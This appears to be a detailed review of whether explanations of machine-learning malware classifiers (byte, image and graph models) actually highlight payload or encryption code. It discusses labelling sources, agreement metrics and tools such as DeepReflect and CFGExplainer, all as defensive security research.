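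The DOS header, by contrast, receives far more attribution than its size would suggest. Suppose that this header and the tiny program after it take up 250 bytes, or 0.024%, of a file that fills MalConv's one-megabyte input. If they receive 7% of the squared attribution, the average for malware, that is about 300 times what an even spread would give them.

Perasso and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and warn that other data or models might change the results. They report averages but not how much individual files varied. An average code share of 0.51 could mean that most files were close to one half, or that some verdicts depended almost entirely on code and others hardly at all.

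### How the 2019 and 2025 results can both hold

Both teams applied integrated gradients, with an empty file as the baseline, to a one-megabyte MalConv trained on EMBER. The first team found that headers influenced the model more than code did, but the second found that code had much more influence than the other regions it measured.

The findings differ partly because the studies measured different regions. The headers that dominated in 2019 were the PE header and the optional header, which Perasso and colleagues did not measure separately. The table includes them in the rest of the file, along with data, resources and any further code sections. For malware, the rest of the file receives about a third of MalConv's attribution, so the headers could have a substantial share.

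That cannot be the whole explanation. Even if the entire remainder belonged to the headers, including the DOS header, their share would be only about 0.40, below the 0.51 for code.

The other difference is that Demetrio and colleagues used signed sums and Perasso and colleagues used sums of squares. Suppose eight code bytes each raise a score by 5 points, seven other code bytes each lower it by 5, and two header bytes each raise it by 5. The signed sum is 5 for the code and 10 for the headers, so the headers appear twice as important. The sum of squares is 375 for the code and 50 for the headers, which gives the code 88% of the total.

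A long code section can contain many opposing effects like these. MalConv may therefore respond to many places in the code, but most of those responses may cancel out, so that a few header fields determine the verdict. The choice of files may also matter, since a breakdown of one program can differ greatly from an average over 210 programs. Computing both sums for the same files, with each header as a separate region, could settle the question.

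### Why a high share for code says little about payloads

The benign files serve as a control because they contain no payload. Code received 54% of MalConv's attribution in benign files and 51% in malware. For BBDNN, the figures were 48% and 55%. Because code received about half the attribution even in files with no payload, a similar share in malware isn't evidence that the networks detected one.

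The networks might still be using different code in benign files and malware, for example standard library functions in the former and password-stealing functions in the latter. Squared scores for a whole section can't distinguish this from a network that responds to patterns left by the compiler in both.

Perasso and colleagues counted the first executable section as code, but in a packed program that section may hold only the unpacking stub or scrambled bytes. An attribution to either would still be in the code section by their definition.

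Even in an unpacked file, the payload can be a small part of the code. The encryption routine in the invented ransomware fills 8,000 of 400,000 code bytes, so a code share of 51% could come entirely from the other 392,000. The test set included 30 ransomware files, but the study reports no separate figures for them and does not divide the code into functions. Caution is warranted because the instruction patterns Coull and Gardner found, such as series of push instructions, are common in programs of every kind.

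### A transformer that reads bytes

Newer byte-based classifiers use transformers, the type of network behind language models, which can relate distant parts of their input to one another. Eljamal and Hendawi took a transformer pre-trained on the bytes of TIFF image files and trained it further on Windows programs. The network merges neighbouring pieces of the input at six of its 12 layers, so later layers work with fewer, longer stretches of the file.

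The network labelled 98.13% of files correctly from the first 50,000 bytes, slightly below the paper's main result, and 98.48% from the first 200,000. Reading four times as much of each file raised accuracy by about a third of a percentage point.

For nearly all the files, the first 50,000 bytes therefore contained enough evidence for a correct verdict, whether or not they included the payload. But those bytes usually include both the headers and some code, and we cannot tell from the accuracy figures how much the network relied on each. Given a longer input, the network might also rely on later parts of the file without becoming much more accurate, if those parts repeat earlier evidence. Eljamal and Hendawi analysed errors by entropy but did not compute attributions for regions of the file, so their study does not establish which bytes produced the verdicts.

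### Heatmaps that separate malware families

Unlike the byte-based studies, most studies of image classifiers use networks that sort malware into families, not networks that tell malicious files from benign ones. A network can sort malware into families without recognising anything malicious. If two families both encrypt documents, encryption won't distinguish them, but a compiler trace or an icon might.

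In *Through the Static*, Brosolo and colleagues rebuilt six published image networks and tested them on two standard benchmarks and their own collection, VX-Zoo, which has about 15,700 files from 15 families. They averaged the heatmaps for each family, then used some of them to guide their examination of the files by hand.

The heatmap for Elkern, an old virus, was bright at the top of the image, which held the PE header, and near the end, which held the resources. In the resources, the researchers found the strings DVCLAL and PACKAGEINFO, which mark a program built with Delphi. They suggest combining these strings with header values, the exports and the entry point to make a signature for the family. Such a signature might identify Elkern well within this collection, but part of it describes the compiler, much like the Rich header in Coull and Gardner's study.

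For Expiro, which steals information, the heatmap highlighted the end of a packed section, where the byte value ff repeated just before a stretch of high entropy. Brosolo and colleagues consider this a meaningful signature. The bytes could also have been padding, since the most active filter in one of Coull and Gardner's networks responded only to padding made of that value. For Vtflooder, which floods online malware scanners with files, the heatmap highlighted an area between two sections, just before the imports. Brosolo and colleagues could not say what it was.

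The best evidence of a network using code comes from the worm WBNA. Its .text section was characteristic of the family, and a network misclassified one sample whose .text section looked very different. This suggests that the network used that section to recognise WBNA, but one misclassified file is weak evidence, and the distinctive part of the code may not be the harmful part.

As a further check, Brosolo and colleagues suggest that if a heatmap highlights known malicious code, such as a payload or an encryption routine, an analyst can confirm that the model is making logical decisions. They do not report carrying out this check, and they did not identify any of the regions they traced by hand as a payload.

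Networks of similar accuracy often highlighted different regions. For a group of trojans called AntiFW, two of the networks relied mainly on the upper part of the image, while a third, EfficientNetB0, relied on another area. The team compared the networks' heatmaps for each family using a similarity index with a maximum of 1, and describes its overall scores as averages over the families. However, the published scores for HiResCAM range from 1.34 to 3.26, so they cannot be averages. If they are totals over the 15 families in VX-Zoo, the averages would be between 0.09 and 0.22, which would mean the heatmaps had little in common. In that case, an explanation of one network would not reliably apply to another, even when both give the same answer.

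*The Road Less Traveled* (Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti, 2025), a companion study, applied the explanation methods HiResCAM, SHAP and occlusion maps to a single, smaller network. Occlusion maps record how the output changes when a patch of the image is covered. For six of the 15 families, the highlighted areas were no more specific than the top and bottom of the file. For AntiFW, all three methods highlighted the header, the only part of those files that did not look obfuscated. For a worm called Debris, the network used an empty area directly after the header. The methods found no consistent pattern for a group called Lamer, although the network classified it reasonably well.

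When the researchers packed files with UPX, a common packer, the highlighted area tended to move to the overlay, which UPX copies unchanged. They left matching image regions to pieces of code for future work.

In that study, Brosolo and colleagues found it reassuring that the network uses the header, because human analysts examine it too. Demetrio and colleagues saw reliance on the header as a flaw. They differ partly over which bytes are involved and what the classifier is for. Import information can give some indication of what a program does, but most of the DOS header cannot. A header that is typical of one virus family may still be a good way to recognise that family in a fixed collection. Relying on it becomes a problem when someone presents the result as evidence that the network recognises the family's behaviour, or when the next version of the virus comes from a different compiler.

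### From heatmaps to named sections

Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology, both from June 2026, refer to parts of the image by the names of file sections instead of descriptions such as "the top of the image". *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications* (de Jonge, 2026) examines an 18-layer image network that sorts 10,010 files into 14 classes, 12 of malware and two of benign programs, with 715 files in each. The files include Windows programs and Linux programs in the ELF format. The network classified 99.93% of the test files correctly.

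The thesis stretches each heatmap to the size of the original image, averages each row of pixels, and then averages the rows in each section. Large sections therefore do not score higher merely because they are large, and the correlation between size and score was at most 0.125. These are the average scores for some sections in Windows programs.

| Section | Usual contents | Grad-CAM | LIME | SHAP |
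|---|---|---|---|---|
| .rdata | Constants and text | 0.692 | 0.619 | 0.420 |
| .eh_frame | Records for handling errors | 0.685 | 0.357 | 0.389 |
| .data | Variables with initial values | 0.634 | 0.532 | 0.410 |
| .text | Code | 0.389 | 0.244 | 0.317 |

All three methods ranked the same three sections highest and scored code lower. Covering the three highest-ranked sections for each family reduced accuracy to below 50%, which suggests that the network relied on those sections.

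The high score for .rdata makes sense because its text can include a ransom demand, for example. The score for .eh_frame is more worrying because compilers generate this section automatically. As de Jonge points out, it mostly reflects the tools that built a program, and the network may have used it to narrow down the possible families.

The method is less precise than the section names suggest. Each score comes from whole rows of a resized image, so small sections that lie close together can end up with the same value. In the Linux files, .init_array and .fini_array, which list code to run when a program starts and stops, have identical average scores with all three methods. The PE header's ranking is also doubtful. It is not among the ten highest-ranked sections in the Windows files, although it dominated in some of the other studies. Grad-CAM used a grid of 7 by 7 cells here, so one row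 of cells covers a seventh of a file. For a 20-kilobyte program, that is nearly 3,000 bytes, several times the size of a typical header.

The other thesis, *Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rietveldt, 2026), suggests that the grid matters. It used what appears to be the same collection, plus 9,725 packed versions made with 11 packing methods. Rietveldt computed heatmaps at four depths in the network and grouped the sections into broad types. The heatmaps came from ScoreCAM, which masks the image with each feature map and measures the class score, so it needs no gradients. For files in which the packer had changed only the code section, the header's score fell sharply at the last and coarsest layer. Most studies compute their heatmaps at that layer, so they may understate the role of headers.

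In the same files, ScoreCAM gave the code section almost as high a score after compression or encryption as before. A separate test suggested that the network did not need the compressed code, so ScoreCAM may have been picking out a conspicuous texture. Rietveldt also mentions that early networks concentrated on debug sections, which hold information for programmers and are often missing from real malware. The dataset's creators removed those sections from every file.

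Both theses used malware whose harmful code had been removed for safety, so their heatmaps could not have highlighted a working payload. Yet the networks distinguished ransomware, spyware and worms almost perfectly, so they must have relied on other differences between the classes, such as text, constants or traces of how the samples were built. Networks trained on malware with a working payload might also use it, but high accuracy in sorting malware into families is not evidence that they do.

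## How do analysts know where the payload or encryption routine is?

Analysts need code labels, which mark the malicious functions or blocks of a program and describe what they do. The studies of byte and image classifiers had no such labels, so they could compare attributions only with headers and sections. Labels can come from published malware reports, rules that recognise known capabilities, leaked malware source code, or people who read the code. Gaps in the labels affect every score based on them.

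### Reading the code by hand

An analyst can work out what each function in a program does by opening the program in a disassembler, or in a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like source code. Ballenthin and Raabe (2020) demonstrate this in *capa* on a program from a training exercise. The program makes sure that only one copy of itself is running, connects to a fixed internet address, compares the reply with the words "sleep" and "exec", and can start a new process. They conclude that it is a backdoor, which lets someone else run programs on the victim's computer.

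None of these steps is malicious on its own, since web browsers also open connections and start processes. An analyst marking the malicious functions has to decide whether to include the connection code or only the code that executes the commands, and competent analysts could reasonably disagree.

The work also requires experience. Ballenthin and Raabe describe a steep learning curve and note that evidence of a program's purpose may be spread over hundreds or thousands of functions.

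### Published malware reports

Reports by security companies are free to use, but they rarely state what each function does. Xuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent*, found no public dataset that labels the functions of compiled malware with techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Reports usually list techniques for the malware as a whole. Those that discuss single functions often show only fragments of code and don't supply the malware file.

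Reports also leave out some of the techniques a program uses. Xuan and colleagues built TTPDetect, which uses a language model to match functions to techniques, and ran it on two recent programs with detailed reports. The reports listed seven techniques that the team could observe in the files. TTPDetect found six of those and 24 others, and manual checks confirmed 21 of the 24. So the reports covered only a quarter of the 28 techniques known to be present. Two programs are a small sample, but anyone who treated these reports as complete would have counted 21 correct findings as errors.

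*Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses expert reports to build MalEval, a benchmark for language models that audit Android apps. It contains 230 malicious apps from 56 families, 25 benign apps and 62 reports. Analysts often write one report for a whole family, so several apps can share a report. The team left out apps whose reports mixed up different variants, but sharing still carries some risk because members of the same family may use different techniques. Xuan and colleagues rejected family-level labels for this reason.

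Zheng and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 to turn the reports into labels. It broke each report down into pieces of evidence, each made up of an action, an asset and a target, such as stealing sensitive data for a command server. The model also assigned broader behaviours from a list of 12, including "Ransom" and "Privacy Stealing". Four security researchers then checked the results and corrected 28 errors, nine of them in the behaviours.

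These labels describe what an app does but not which of its functions do it, and an app has on average about 2,600 functions that can be reached when it runs. MalEval has the tested models cite functions to support each claim. Because there are no function labels to check the citations against, three other language models judge whether the cited functions support the claim.

The seven models tested, all from 2024 or 2025, scored between 58% and 92% on that check. Their F1 scores for reproducing the reports' evidence were 7% to 30%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' difficulty in combining clues from several functions. Incomplete reports may explain some of the gap, because correct evidence counts as a false positive if the report doesn't mention it.

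### Capability rules

Rules make labelling much less work. FLARE, a team at the security company Mandiant, maintains capa, a free tool that searches programs for known capabilities. According to its project page, Mandiant's *capa*, expert reverse engineers write the rules. Each rule combines features such as function names, numbers and text. For example, the rule for creating a TCP socket, a common type of network connection, requires the numbers 6, 1 and 2 and a call to a socket function, all within one block of code without branches. Other rules apply to a whole function or file.

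The tool can also list the address of every match. In FLARE's example, capa finds that the function at address 0x4011C0 runs a shell command and captures the output. The evidence includes the string "cmd.exe" and calls to CreateProcess and CreatePipe, and an analyst can look up each of these in a disassembler.

Capa misses any capability that no rule describes. A match also doesn't prove malice, since backup programs and ransomware both read and write many files.

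An explanation may also agree with capa's labels only because capa's rules and the classifier respond to the same surface features. If a network has learned that "cmd.exe" and CreatePipe are common in malware, its attributions will agree well with capa's labels, even if it has learned nothing about how a function uses them.

### Malware compiled from leaked source code

Source code is easier to label than machine code because it still has the programmer's names and structure. Xuan and colleagues collected 18 leaked malware projects written in C or C++. Two of them independently matched functions to ATT&CK techniques, recorded the lines that justified each label, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team compiled each project and stripped the function names and other symbols from the result.

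Compilation generally preserves function boundaries, so each label could be transferred to the matching function in the compiled program. However, an optimising compiler may merge a short function into its caller, which would leave the label without a function of its own. After removing duplicates, the team had 210 labels, each pairing one of 122 functions with one of 42 techniques.

The compiled programs contain far more functions than the source code, as these four projects show.

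| Project | Functions in source | Functions in compiled program | Increase | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keylogger | 25 | 1,361 | 54-fold | 13 |
| Alina, which attacks shop tills | 121 | 4,474 | 37-fold | 28 |
| Conti, ransomware | 505 | 5,067 | 10-fold | 20 |
| PredatorTheStealer | 3,737 | 7,314 | 2-fold | 30 |

Xuan and colleagues describe the increase as up to 40 times, although their figures for Keylogger give 54. The extra functions are mostly helpers that the compiler generates and library code that the linker copies into the program. Calling one library function can bring in many others that it depends on. A small program can therefore consist almost entirely of code that its author didn't write.

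Source code has leaked for only some malware. The researchers also choose the compiler and its settings, so their version of Conti may lack traces that a classifier learned from the criminals' own copies. A classifier that relies on those traces could behave differently on the two versions.

A technique label doesn't always mean that a function is malicious, either. Process Discovery applies to code that lists the running programs, whatever its purpose, but Data Staged applies only if there are signs that the program is collecting data to send it out. One function in the dataset saves browser cookies to a file. A language model given only this function classified it as not staging data, because nothing in it showed that the cookies would be sent anywhere.

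TTPDetect could in principle produce labels automatically. In a test on 181 functions, it averaged 93% precision and 94% recall over the 14 techniques that had at least five labels in the dataset. Those techniques don't include Data Encrypted for Impact or Deobfuscate/Decode Files or Information, so the test doesn't show how well the tool identifies code that encrypts a victim's files or decrypts a hidden payload.

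### Measuring agreement with the labels

Suppose that a program has 2,000 functions, 40 of them labelled malicious. An analyst ranks the functions by attribution and finds that eight of the top 20 have a malicious label. Precision among the top 20 is 8/20, or 40%, and recall is 8/40, or 20%. The Jaccard index divides the number of functions in both sets by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|E \cap G|}{|E \cup G|} = \frac{8}{20 + 40 - 8} \approx 0.15$$

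Here $E$ is the set of highlighted functions and $G$ is the set of labelled ones. With 40 labelled functions, even a perfect top 20 would reach only 0.5 for recall and for the Jaccard index. Scores are therefore hard to compare between studies that highlight or label different numbers of functions.

A cut-off at 20 also ignores how strongly the explanation highlights each item. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating line-level localization ability of learning-based code vulnerability detection models*, use a version without a cut-off:

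$$J = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}$$

where $r_l$ is the relevance of line $l$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $g_l$ is 1 for a labelled line and 0 for any other. They studied networks that look for security flaws in source code, not malware. The most accurate had an F1 score of 0.93. For the networks trained and tested on the same dataset, the overlap was only about 0.08 to 0.12.

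A baseline is needed to judge whether those overlaps are as poor as they look. An explanation that gave every line a relevance of 1 would score the fraction of lines that are labelled, which is 0.10 if one line in ten has a label.

Rank curves, such as the ROC curve, use the whole ranking. For each position in the ranking, the ROC curve plots the share of malicious functions at or above that position against the share of other functions at or above it. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious function ranks above a randomly chosen other function. This area averages 0.5 for a random ranking and is 1 for a perfect one.

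This area can be misleadingly high when malicious functions are rare. If the 40 malicious functions hold ranks 101 to 140, each ranks above 1,860 of the 1,960 non-malicious functions, so the area is 0.95, but an analyst who reads the top 20 finds none of them. A precision-recall curve shows the problem, because precision is zero for the first 100 functions and never rises above 29%. Analysts can use the same measures to evaluate tools built to locate malicious functions, such as DeepReflect.

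### What chance would achieve

A random choice of 20 of the 2,000 functions would contain 20 × 40/2,000 = 0.4 malicious ones on average, a precision of 2%. It would contain at least one about a third of the time and two or more about 6% of the time, so a single hit in the top 20 is weak evidence that an explanation finds malicious code. Eight hits are 20 times the random average.

That baseline may still be too easy to beat. Suppose 1,800 of the functions come from libraries and the compiler. A ranking that only separated the malware author's own code from the rest would draw its top 20 from the other 200 functions. On average, four of those 20 would be malicious, so eight hits is only twice what this ranking would achieve.

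The difference is just as large for the compiled version of Conti. Its 20 labels cover at most 20 functions, so a random top 20 would contain fewer than 0.1 labelled functions on average if drawn from all 5,067 functions, and up to 0.8 if drawn from the 505 in the source code. Ranking functions by length is another useful baseline, because summed attributions favour long functions.

### Why a classifier may rightly ignore encryption

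Encryption routines are fairly easy to find, because many ciphers use distinctive constants and many programs call standard library functions. But benign programs encrypt data too. *Explaining the Use of Cryptographic API in Android Malware* (Janovsky, Maiorca and colleagues, 2023) measured how often 603,937 apps, about half of them malicious, called Android's built-in cryptographic functions. The study tried to exclude third-party libraries, to count only calls from code the app developers wrote themselves. Among apps from 2012, it found such calls in 53.1% of the malicious ones and 27.4% of the benign ones.

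At those rates, if half the apps in a collection are malicious, finding a cryptographic call in an app raises the probability that it is malicious from 50% to 66%. If only one app in 100 is malicious, the probability rises from 1% to about 2%. It would therefore be appropriate for a classifier to give such calls little weight.

The choice of cipher was more informative at first. In 2012, the old cipher DES accounted for 56% of the malicious apps' calls to symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and 17% of the benign apps' calls. By 2016, DES had fallen to 23% in malware, and the newer AES had risen from 12% to 45%. A classifier that relied on DES would have been using real encryption code, but that evidence would have become much weaker within four years.

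Janovsky and colleagues also trained a classifier on cryptographic features alone. Its F1 score was 62.4%, lower than the 66.7% it would have scored by flagging every app, since half of the test apps were malicious. Adding the features to a deliberately weakened version of another detector raised that detector's F1 score from 76.5% to 81.3%, so they carried some information.

For one malicious app, SHAP ranked the number of times the code requested DES in a particular mode highest among the app's features. The researchers disassembled the app and found that it used DES to encrypt the phone's device ID and other sensitive information before sending them out. The count of DES requests had led them to malicious code, but they had to read that code to learn what the encryption was for.

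*Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (Aboelmagd, Ahasan and colleagues, 2026) compares ransomware with a benign encryption program. The first stage of its detector uses decision trees to examine files without running them. For the ransomware sample, SHAP gave the most weight to a "crypto-constant score", whose name suggests it measures constants typical of ciphers. The benign program also had a cryptographic signal, but its imports and instruction patterns outweighed that signal, and the detector classified the program correctly.

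A valid code signature also helped lower the benign program's score. A signature identifies a publisher but doesn't show what the encryption is for, so it would be useful to know how the detector treats an unsigned encryption tool. The comparison covers only two programs, too few to show how often the detector makes this distinction.

A classifier trained to tell ransomware from encryption tools might give the cipher almost no weight, because programs in both groups contain one. It could do better by relying on code that searches for every document on the disk or displays a ransom demand. An analyst who had labelled only the encryption routine would then find little overlap between the labelled code and the code the classifier relied on, even though both were part of the payload.

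### What a poor match can mean

An explanation might give the invented ransomware's 8,000-byte encryption routine almost no attribution for several reasons, and each requires a different check.

| Possible reason | What may have happened | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor model | The verdict depends on the headers | Change the headers and compare the scores |
| Poor explanation | The classifier uses the routine, but the method highlights something else | Alter the routine and compare the scores |
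| Incomplete labels | The highlighted code deletes backups, but nobody labelled it | Read the highlighted code |
| Code that isn't distinctive | Benign training files contain the same cipher | Count how often it occurs in them |

More than one reason can apply at once, and research on security flaws shows that they are hard to separate. In one example from Pintore and colleagues, the labelled flaw is a call to strcpy, which copies text without checking that it fits. The network correctly flagged the function, but the explanation marked other lines as highly relevant, including a call to memcpy, another copying function. Among 10,018 flawed functions in the network's training dataset, memcpy appears in 766 and strcpy in 36. The network may have learned to associate memcpy with flaws, but Pintore and colleagues acknowledge that mismatches can also come from the explanation method.

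Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Fidelity* that explanations could score high on fidelity, a measure of how well they reflect the model's predictions, and still match the labels poorly. For one detector of security flaws, the explanations scored 74% to 92% on fidelity but covered 7% to 64% of the lines that trigger the flaws. Cheng and colleagues blame both the explanation methods and the detectors.

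They also repaired some of the flaws by hand, and the detectors still classified many of the repaired functions as vulnerable. That result doesn't depend on any explanation method, so it is stronger evidence of a problem with the detectors themselves.

### Labels on code that the classifier cannot see

Agreement can also be low because the labelled code isn't in the classifier's input. Analysts usually label packed malware after unpacking it, so the labels describe instructions that a static classifier never receives.

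FLARE's documentation includes an example in which capa warns that its static results for a packed program may be misleading or incomplete. When capa is given a record of the same program running in an isolated environment, it finds encryption through Windows functions and code that collects information from file-transfer programs such as FileZilla. Even if these findings are correct, they may not help locate what a static classifier relied on. They may also be incomplete, because the record covers only the code that ran.

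Packing can also cause the opposite labelling error by hiding encryption that is present. Janovsky and colleagues took 4,444 malicious apps from 2018 to 2020 in which their static scan had found no cryptographic calls, and analysed them as they ran. Of these apps, 98% were packed and 83% used encryption functions, so a "no encryption" label based on the static scan would have been wrong for most of them.

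The same problem affects benchmarks built from reports. In MalEval, 41 of the 230 malicious apps are packed. The tested models work from static code, but the reports may describe behaviour hidden inside the packed part. Some of the models' errors could therefore be due to missing input rather than poor reasoning.

Cutting off long inputs has a similar effect. About 40% of the flawed functions that Pintore and colleagues used were too long for the networks, which received only the beginning of each. If the labelled line came after the cut, no explanation could have highlighted it.

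When a classifier receives only part of a file, an analyst can calculate agreement between the explanation and the labels over that part alone, and report how much labelled code fell outside it. Without this restriction, if 15 of 40 malicious functions fell outside, even a perfect explanation would have a recall of only 62.5% (25 of 40). For packed files, the analyst can label the unpacking stub and the packed block instead, and test whether the classifier relies on either.

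## Do classifiers that read functions and control flow find the malicious code?

Classifiers that read functions and control flow sometimes find the malicious code. On three pieces of malware with labelled functions, the best published explanations ranked malicious functions well above most others. In some case studies, they also pointed to code that steals passwords or encrypts files. Other explanations did little better than chance. The comparisons with labels cover very little malware, and one of the best-known percentages comes from a setting the researchers chose.

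### Looking for unusual code

*DeepReflect* (Downing, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) searches for malicious functions without a malware classifier. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, using only benign programs. The autoencoder should learn to reconstruct the kinds of code that are common in benign software and do badly on code that was rare or absent in its training data.

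DeepReflect represents each program as a table with 18 columns and a row for each of the first 20,000 basic blocks (stretches of code without branches). The columns count the block's instructions by type and its calls to ten categories of Windows functions, such as network and registry functions, and describe its place in the control-flow graph. DeepReflect highlights blocks whose reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original and reconstructed values, exceeds a threshold. A function's score is the sum of its blocks' errors.

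DeepReflect therefore detects unusual code and doesn't explain a classifier, since there is no verdict to explain. Unusual code isn't always malicious. Downing and colleagues point out that if the training programs never used the network, all network code would look suspicious, and that if they included remote desktop software, the tool might miss malware that controls a computer remotely. But the study supplied the labelled functions that a later test of classifier explanations uses. It also sets a useful standard, because an explanation of a malware classifier ought to find malicious code better than a method that has never been trained on malware.

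### What DeepReflect's 80% and 85% measure

Downing and colleagues report in their abstract that DeepReflect found 80% of malware components, compared with 43% for capa, FLARE's rule-based tool. The test used three programs with available source code: rbot, which lets attackers control infected computers through a chat network, and the banking malware pegasus and carbanak. They marked the malicious functions in the source code and matched them to the compiled programs by their text strings and Windows calls. They could not locate 14% to 30% of the malicious functions, depending on the program, and counted those as benign.

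The researchers fixed the 80% themselves by using each program's labels to choose the threshold at which DeepReflect found 80% of the malicious functions. An analyst with a new file has no labels, so they can't set the threshold this way. Any detector that ranks functions can reach 80% if the user accepts enough false alarms, whereas capa has no such threshold to adjust because its rules either match or don't.

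The results below use a stricter threshold, meant to keep false alarms at about 5% of the benign functions. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Program | Functions | Labelled malicious | Highlighted | Highlighted and malicious | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rbot | 440 | 92 (21%) | 62 | 39 | 63% | 42% |
| pegasus | 536 | 49 (9%) | 102 | 22 | 22% | 45% |
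| carbanak | 2,236 | 56 (2.5%) | 77 | 8 | 10% | 14% |

DeepReflect's precision was two to four times that of random choice, but it missed most of the labelled functions. The study reports a combined recall of 40% at this threshold, although the counts give 35%.

The other headline figure is an 85% cut in the number of functions an analyst has to review, measured on 25,206 malware samples (the abstract says over 26,000) at the stricter threshold. On average, DeepReflect highlighted 24 functions in a program with 664. Nobody labelled all the functions in these samples, so the 85% doesn't show whether the tool set aside the right ones.

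The highlighted functions were also long, averaging 96 blocks compared with 17 for all functions. If those averages are right, an analyst would still have to read about a fifth of the code. But they may be wrong, because the published maximum is larger for highlighted functions than for all functions, which is impossible if both figures cover the same programs.

Five experienced analysts examined a random sample of 177 highlighted functions from the largest malware families. Of the 119 whose labels they agreed on, 60.5% were malicious. This is probably the study's most useful figure for deciding whether to use the tool, because it is based on analysts' reading of real malware code.

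Downing and colleagues also report that DeepReflect found rbot's keylogger, which capa missed because rbot doesn't look up the names of the Windows functions it needs until it runs. DeepReflect missed a function that launches denial-of-service attacks, perhaps because that function mostly calls others that carry them out. After checking some apparent false alarms in pegasus, the researchers decided that the functions were malicious and corrected the labels. The corrections may well be right, but correcting labels in response to one tool's output tends to favour that tool.

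Downing and colleagues also trained a neural network classifier to recognise malware families and benign files. Its test accuracy was 84%. They used SHAP to rank functions by their contribution to the classifier's output. Of the 100 top-ranked functions, 49% were malicious for rbot, 14% for pegasus and 1% for carbanak, where choosing functions at random would have given 2.5%. The classifier used simpler features than DeepReflect because it did not train properly on the full set, so the comparison doesn't show whether the features, the classifier or SHAP caused the poor results.

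### Scoring blocks in a control-flow graph

*CFGExplainer* (Herath, Wakodikar and colleagues, 2022) explains a graph neural network that sorts programs into 11 malware families and a benign class. The network represents each basic block as a 128-number embedding. It classified 98% of the programs correctly.

CFGExplainer adds two small networks. One gives block $i$ a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, based on its embedding $z_i$. The other receives the weighted embeddings $s_i z_i$ and tries to predict the label that the original classifier chose. Training adjusts both together to minimise

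$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the second network gives to the classifier's label for program $j$, and $m$ is the number of programs in a training batch. Blocks that help to predict the label should end up with high scores. Nothing in this formula penalises high scores for useless blocks, so the order of the scores is more informative than their size.

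To explain one program, CFGExplainer removes the lowest-scoring tenth of the blocks, recalculates the embeddings and scores, and repeats this until only the top tenth is left. Blocks removed later rank higher, and those never removed rank highest. An explanation took about four minutes, compared with 43 for GNNExplainer.

Herath and colleagues tested the rankings by giving the original classifier only the top-ranked blocks. With the top 20%, it classified 71% of programs correctly on average, ranging from 45% for the Sdbot family to 96% for Swizzor. The average was 17% for blocks chosen by GNNExplainer and 34% for those chosen by PGExplainer, another graph explainer. Guessing among 12 equally common classes would be right 8% of the time.

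CFGExplainer is clearly better than competing methods at finding a small part of the graph that is enough for the classifier, but that part need not be malicious. On benign programs, which contain no malicious code, the classifier was 73% accurate using the top 20% of blocks, slightly above the overall average.

The researchers read the top 20% of blocks in 11 to 15 samples from each family to find out what the highlighted code does. The most convincing case is Ldpinch, which steals passwords. Its highlighted blocks started a process and connected it to the network. One thread sent out the process's output, and another passed incoming data to the process. Together, these steps would let someone else operate the computer.

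The smaller patterns they describe are less convincing. They suspect "code manipulation" where an instruction overwrites the register EAX straight after a function call, because EAX normally holds the function's result. One of their examples follows a call to Sleep, a Windows function that pauses a program and returns no result, so an ordinary compiler can reuse the register. Another follows a call to SEH_prolog, a helper routine that Microsoft's compiler inserts. These blocks may have helped to identify a family, but they look like compiler artefacts.

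The case studies had no labelled functions to compare against, and Herath and colleagues did not count how often the same patterns occurred in the blocks that CFGExplainer ranked low. The largest graph had 7,352 blocks, so its top 20% would be about 1,470. An analyst who looks for something suspicious in that much code will often find it, even if the ranking is poor.

### Tracing calls to functions that experts annotated

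Chen, Lin and colleagues compared explanations with experts' notes in *Guided Malware Sample Analysis based on Graph Neural Networks* (2023). Their system, MalwareExpert, uses a graph whose nodes are functions and whose edges are calls between them. It classified 97.4% of test files correctly when each node carried an embedding of the function's instructions, but only 68% when the nodes were blank. Most of the useful information was therefore inside the functions rather than in the shape of the graph.

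The notes came from Lumina, a service where users of the disassembler IDA Pro share function names and comments. Chen and colleagues found annotated functions for three ransomware programs: 43 for Lockbit, 30 for Phobos and 16 for WannaCry. They assumed that people annotate the functions that matter to their analysis. This is reasonable, but an annotated function isn't necessarily malicious.

The explanations rank calls, so the researchers measured how many of the top-ranked calls an analyst would have to check to get within a few calls of every annotated function. The best case was Phobos, where the top 2% was enough if the analyst followed up to three further calls from either end of each one. The abstract describes this as 2% of functions, but it is 2% of calls, or about 16 of Phobos's 807.

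This result is weak evidence because three steps can cover much of a program. Phobos has 291 functions, each of which calls 2.8 others on average. If few of the paths overlap, three steps forwards from one function reach about 30 others, and three steps backwards reach about as many. Sixteen calls connect up to 32 functions, so even 16 random calls might come within three steps of every annotated function. Chen and colleagues compared three explanation methods with one another but not with a random ranking.

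For WannaCry, GNNExplainer needed 90% of the calls, which makes the explanation almost useless. The program has only 1.3 calls per function, so three steps cover far less of it, which may partly explain the difference from Phobos. The researchers then retrained the classifier after adding 200 ransomware samples to the training data, which had previously contained none. GNNExplainer now needed only 15% of WannaCry's calls, and the classifier's detection performance stayed similar. WannaCry's structure can't explain this drop, because the file was the same.

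Chen and colleagues think that the original classifier recognised WannaCry by behaviour common to many kinds of malware, such as restarting after a reboot, because it had not been trained on ransomware. If so, the poor explanation may have accurately described a classifier that ignored the encryption. However, the evidence is thin because it comes from one file and one retraining. The measure also depends on the last annotated function to be reached, so a single function could account for most of the change.

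The system was also useful on a packed sample of WastedLocker, ransomware whose first stage is a custom packer. The ten highest-ranked calls included the functions that decrypt and load the hidden program, which is about the best result possible for a packed file.

### Attention over functions

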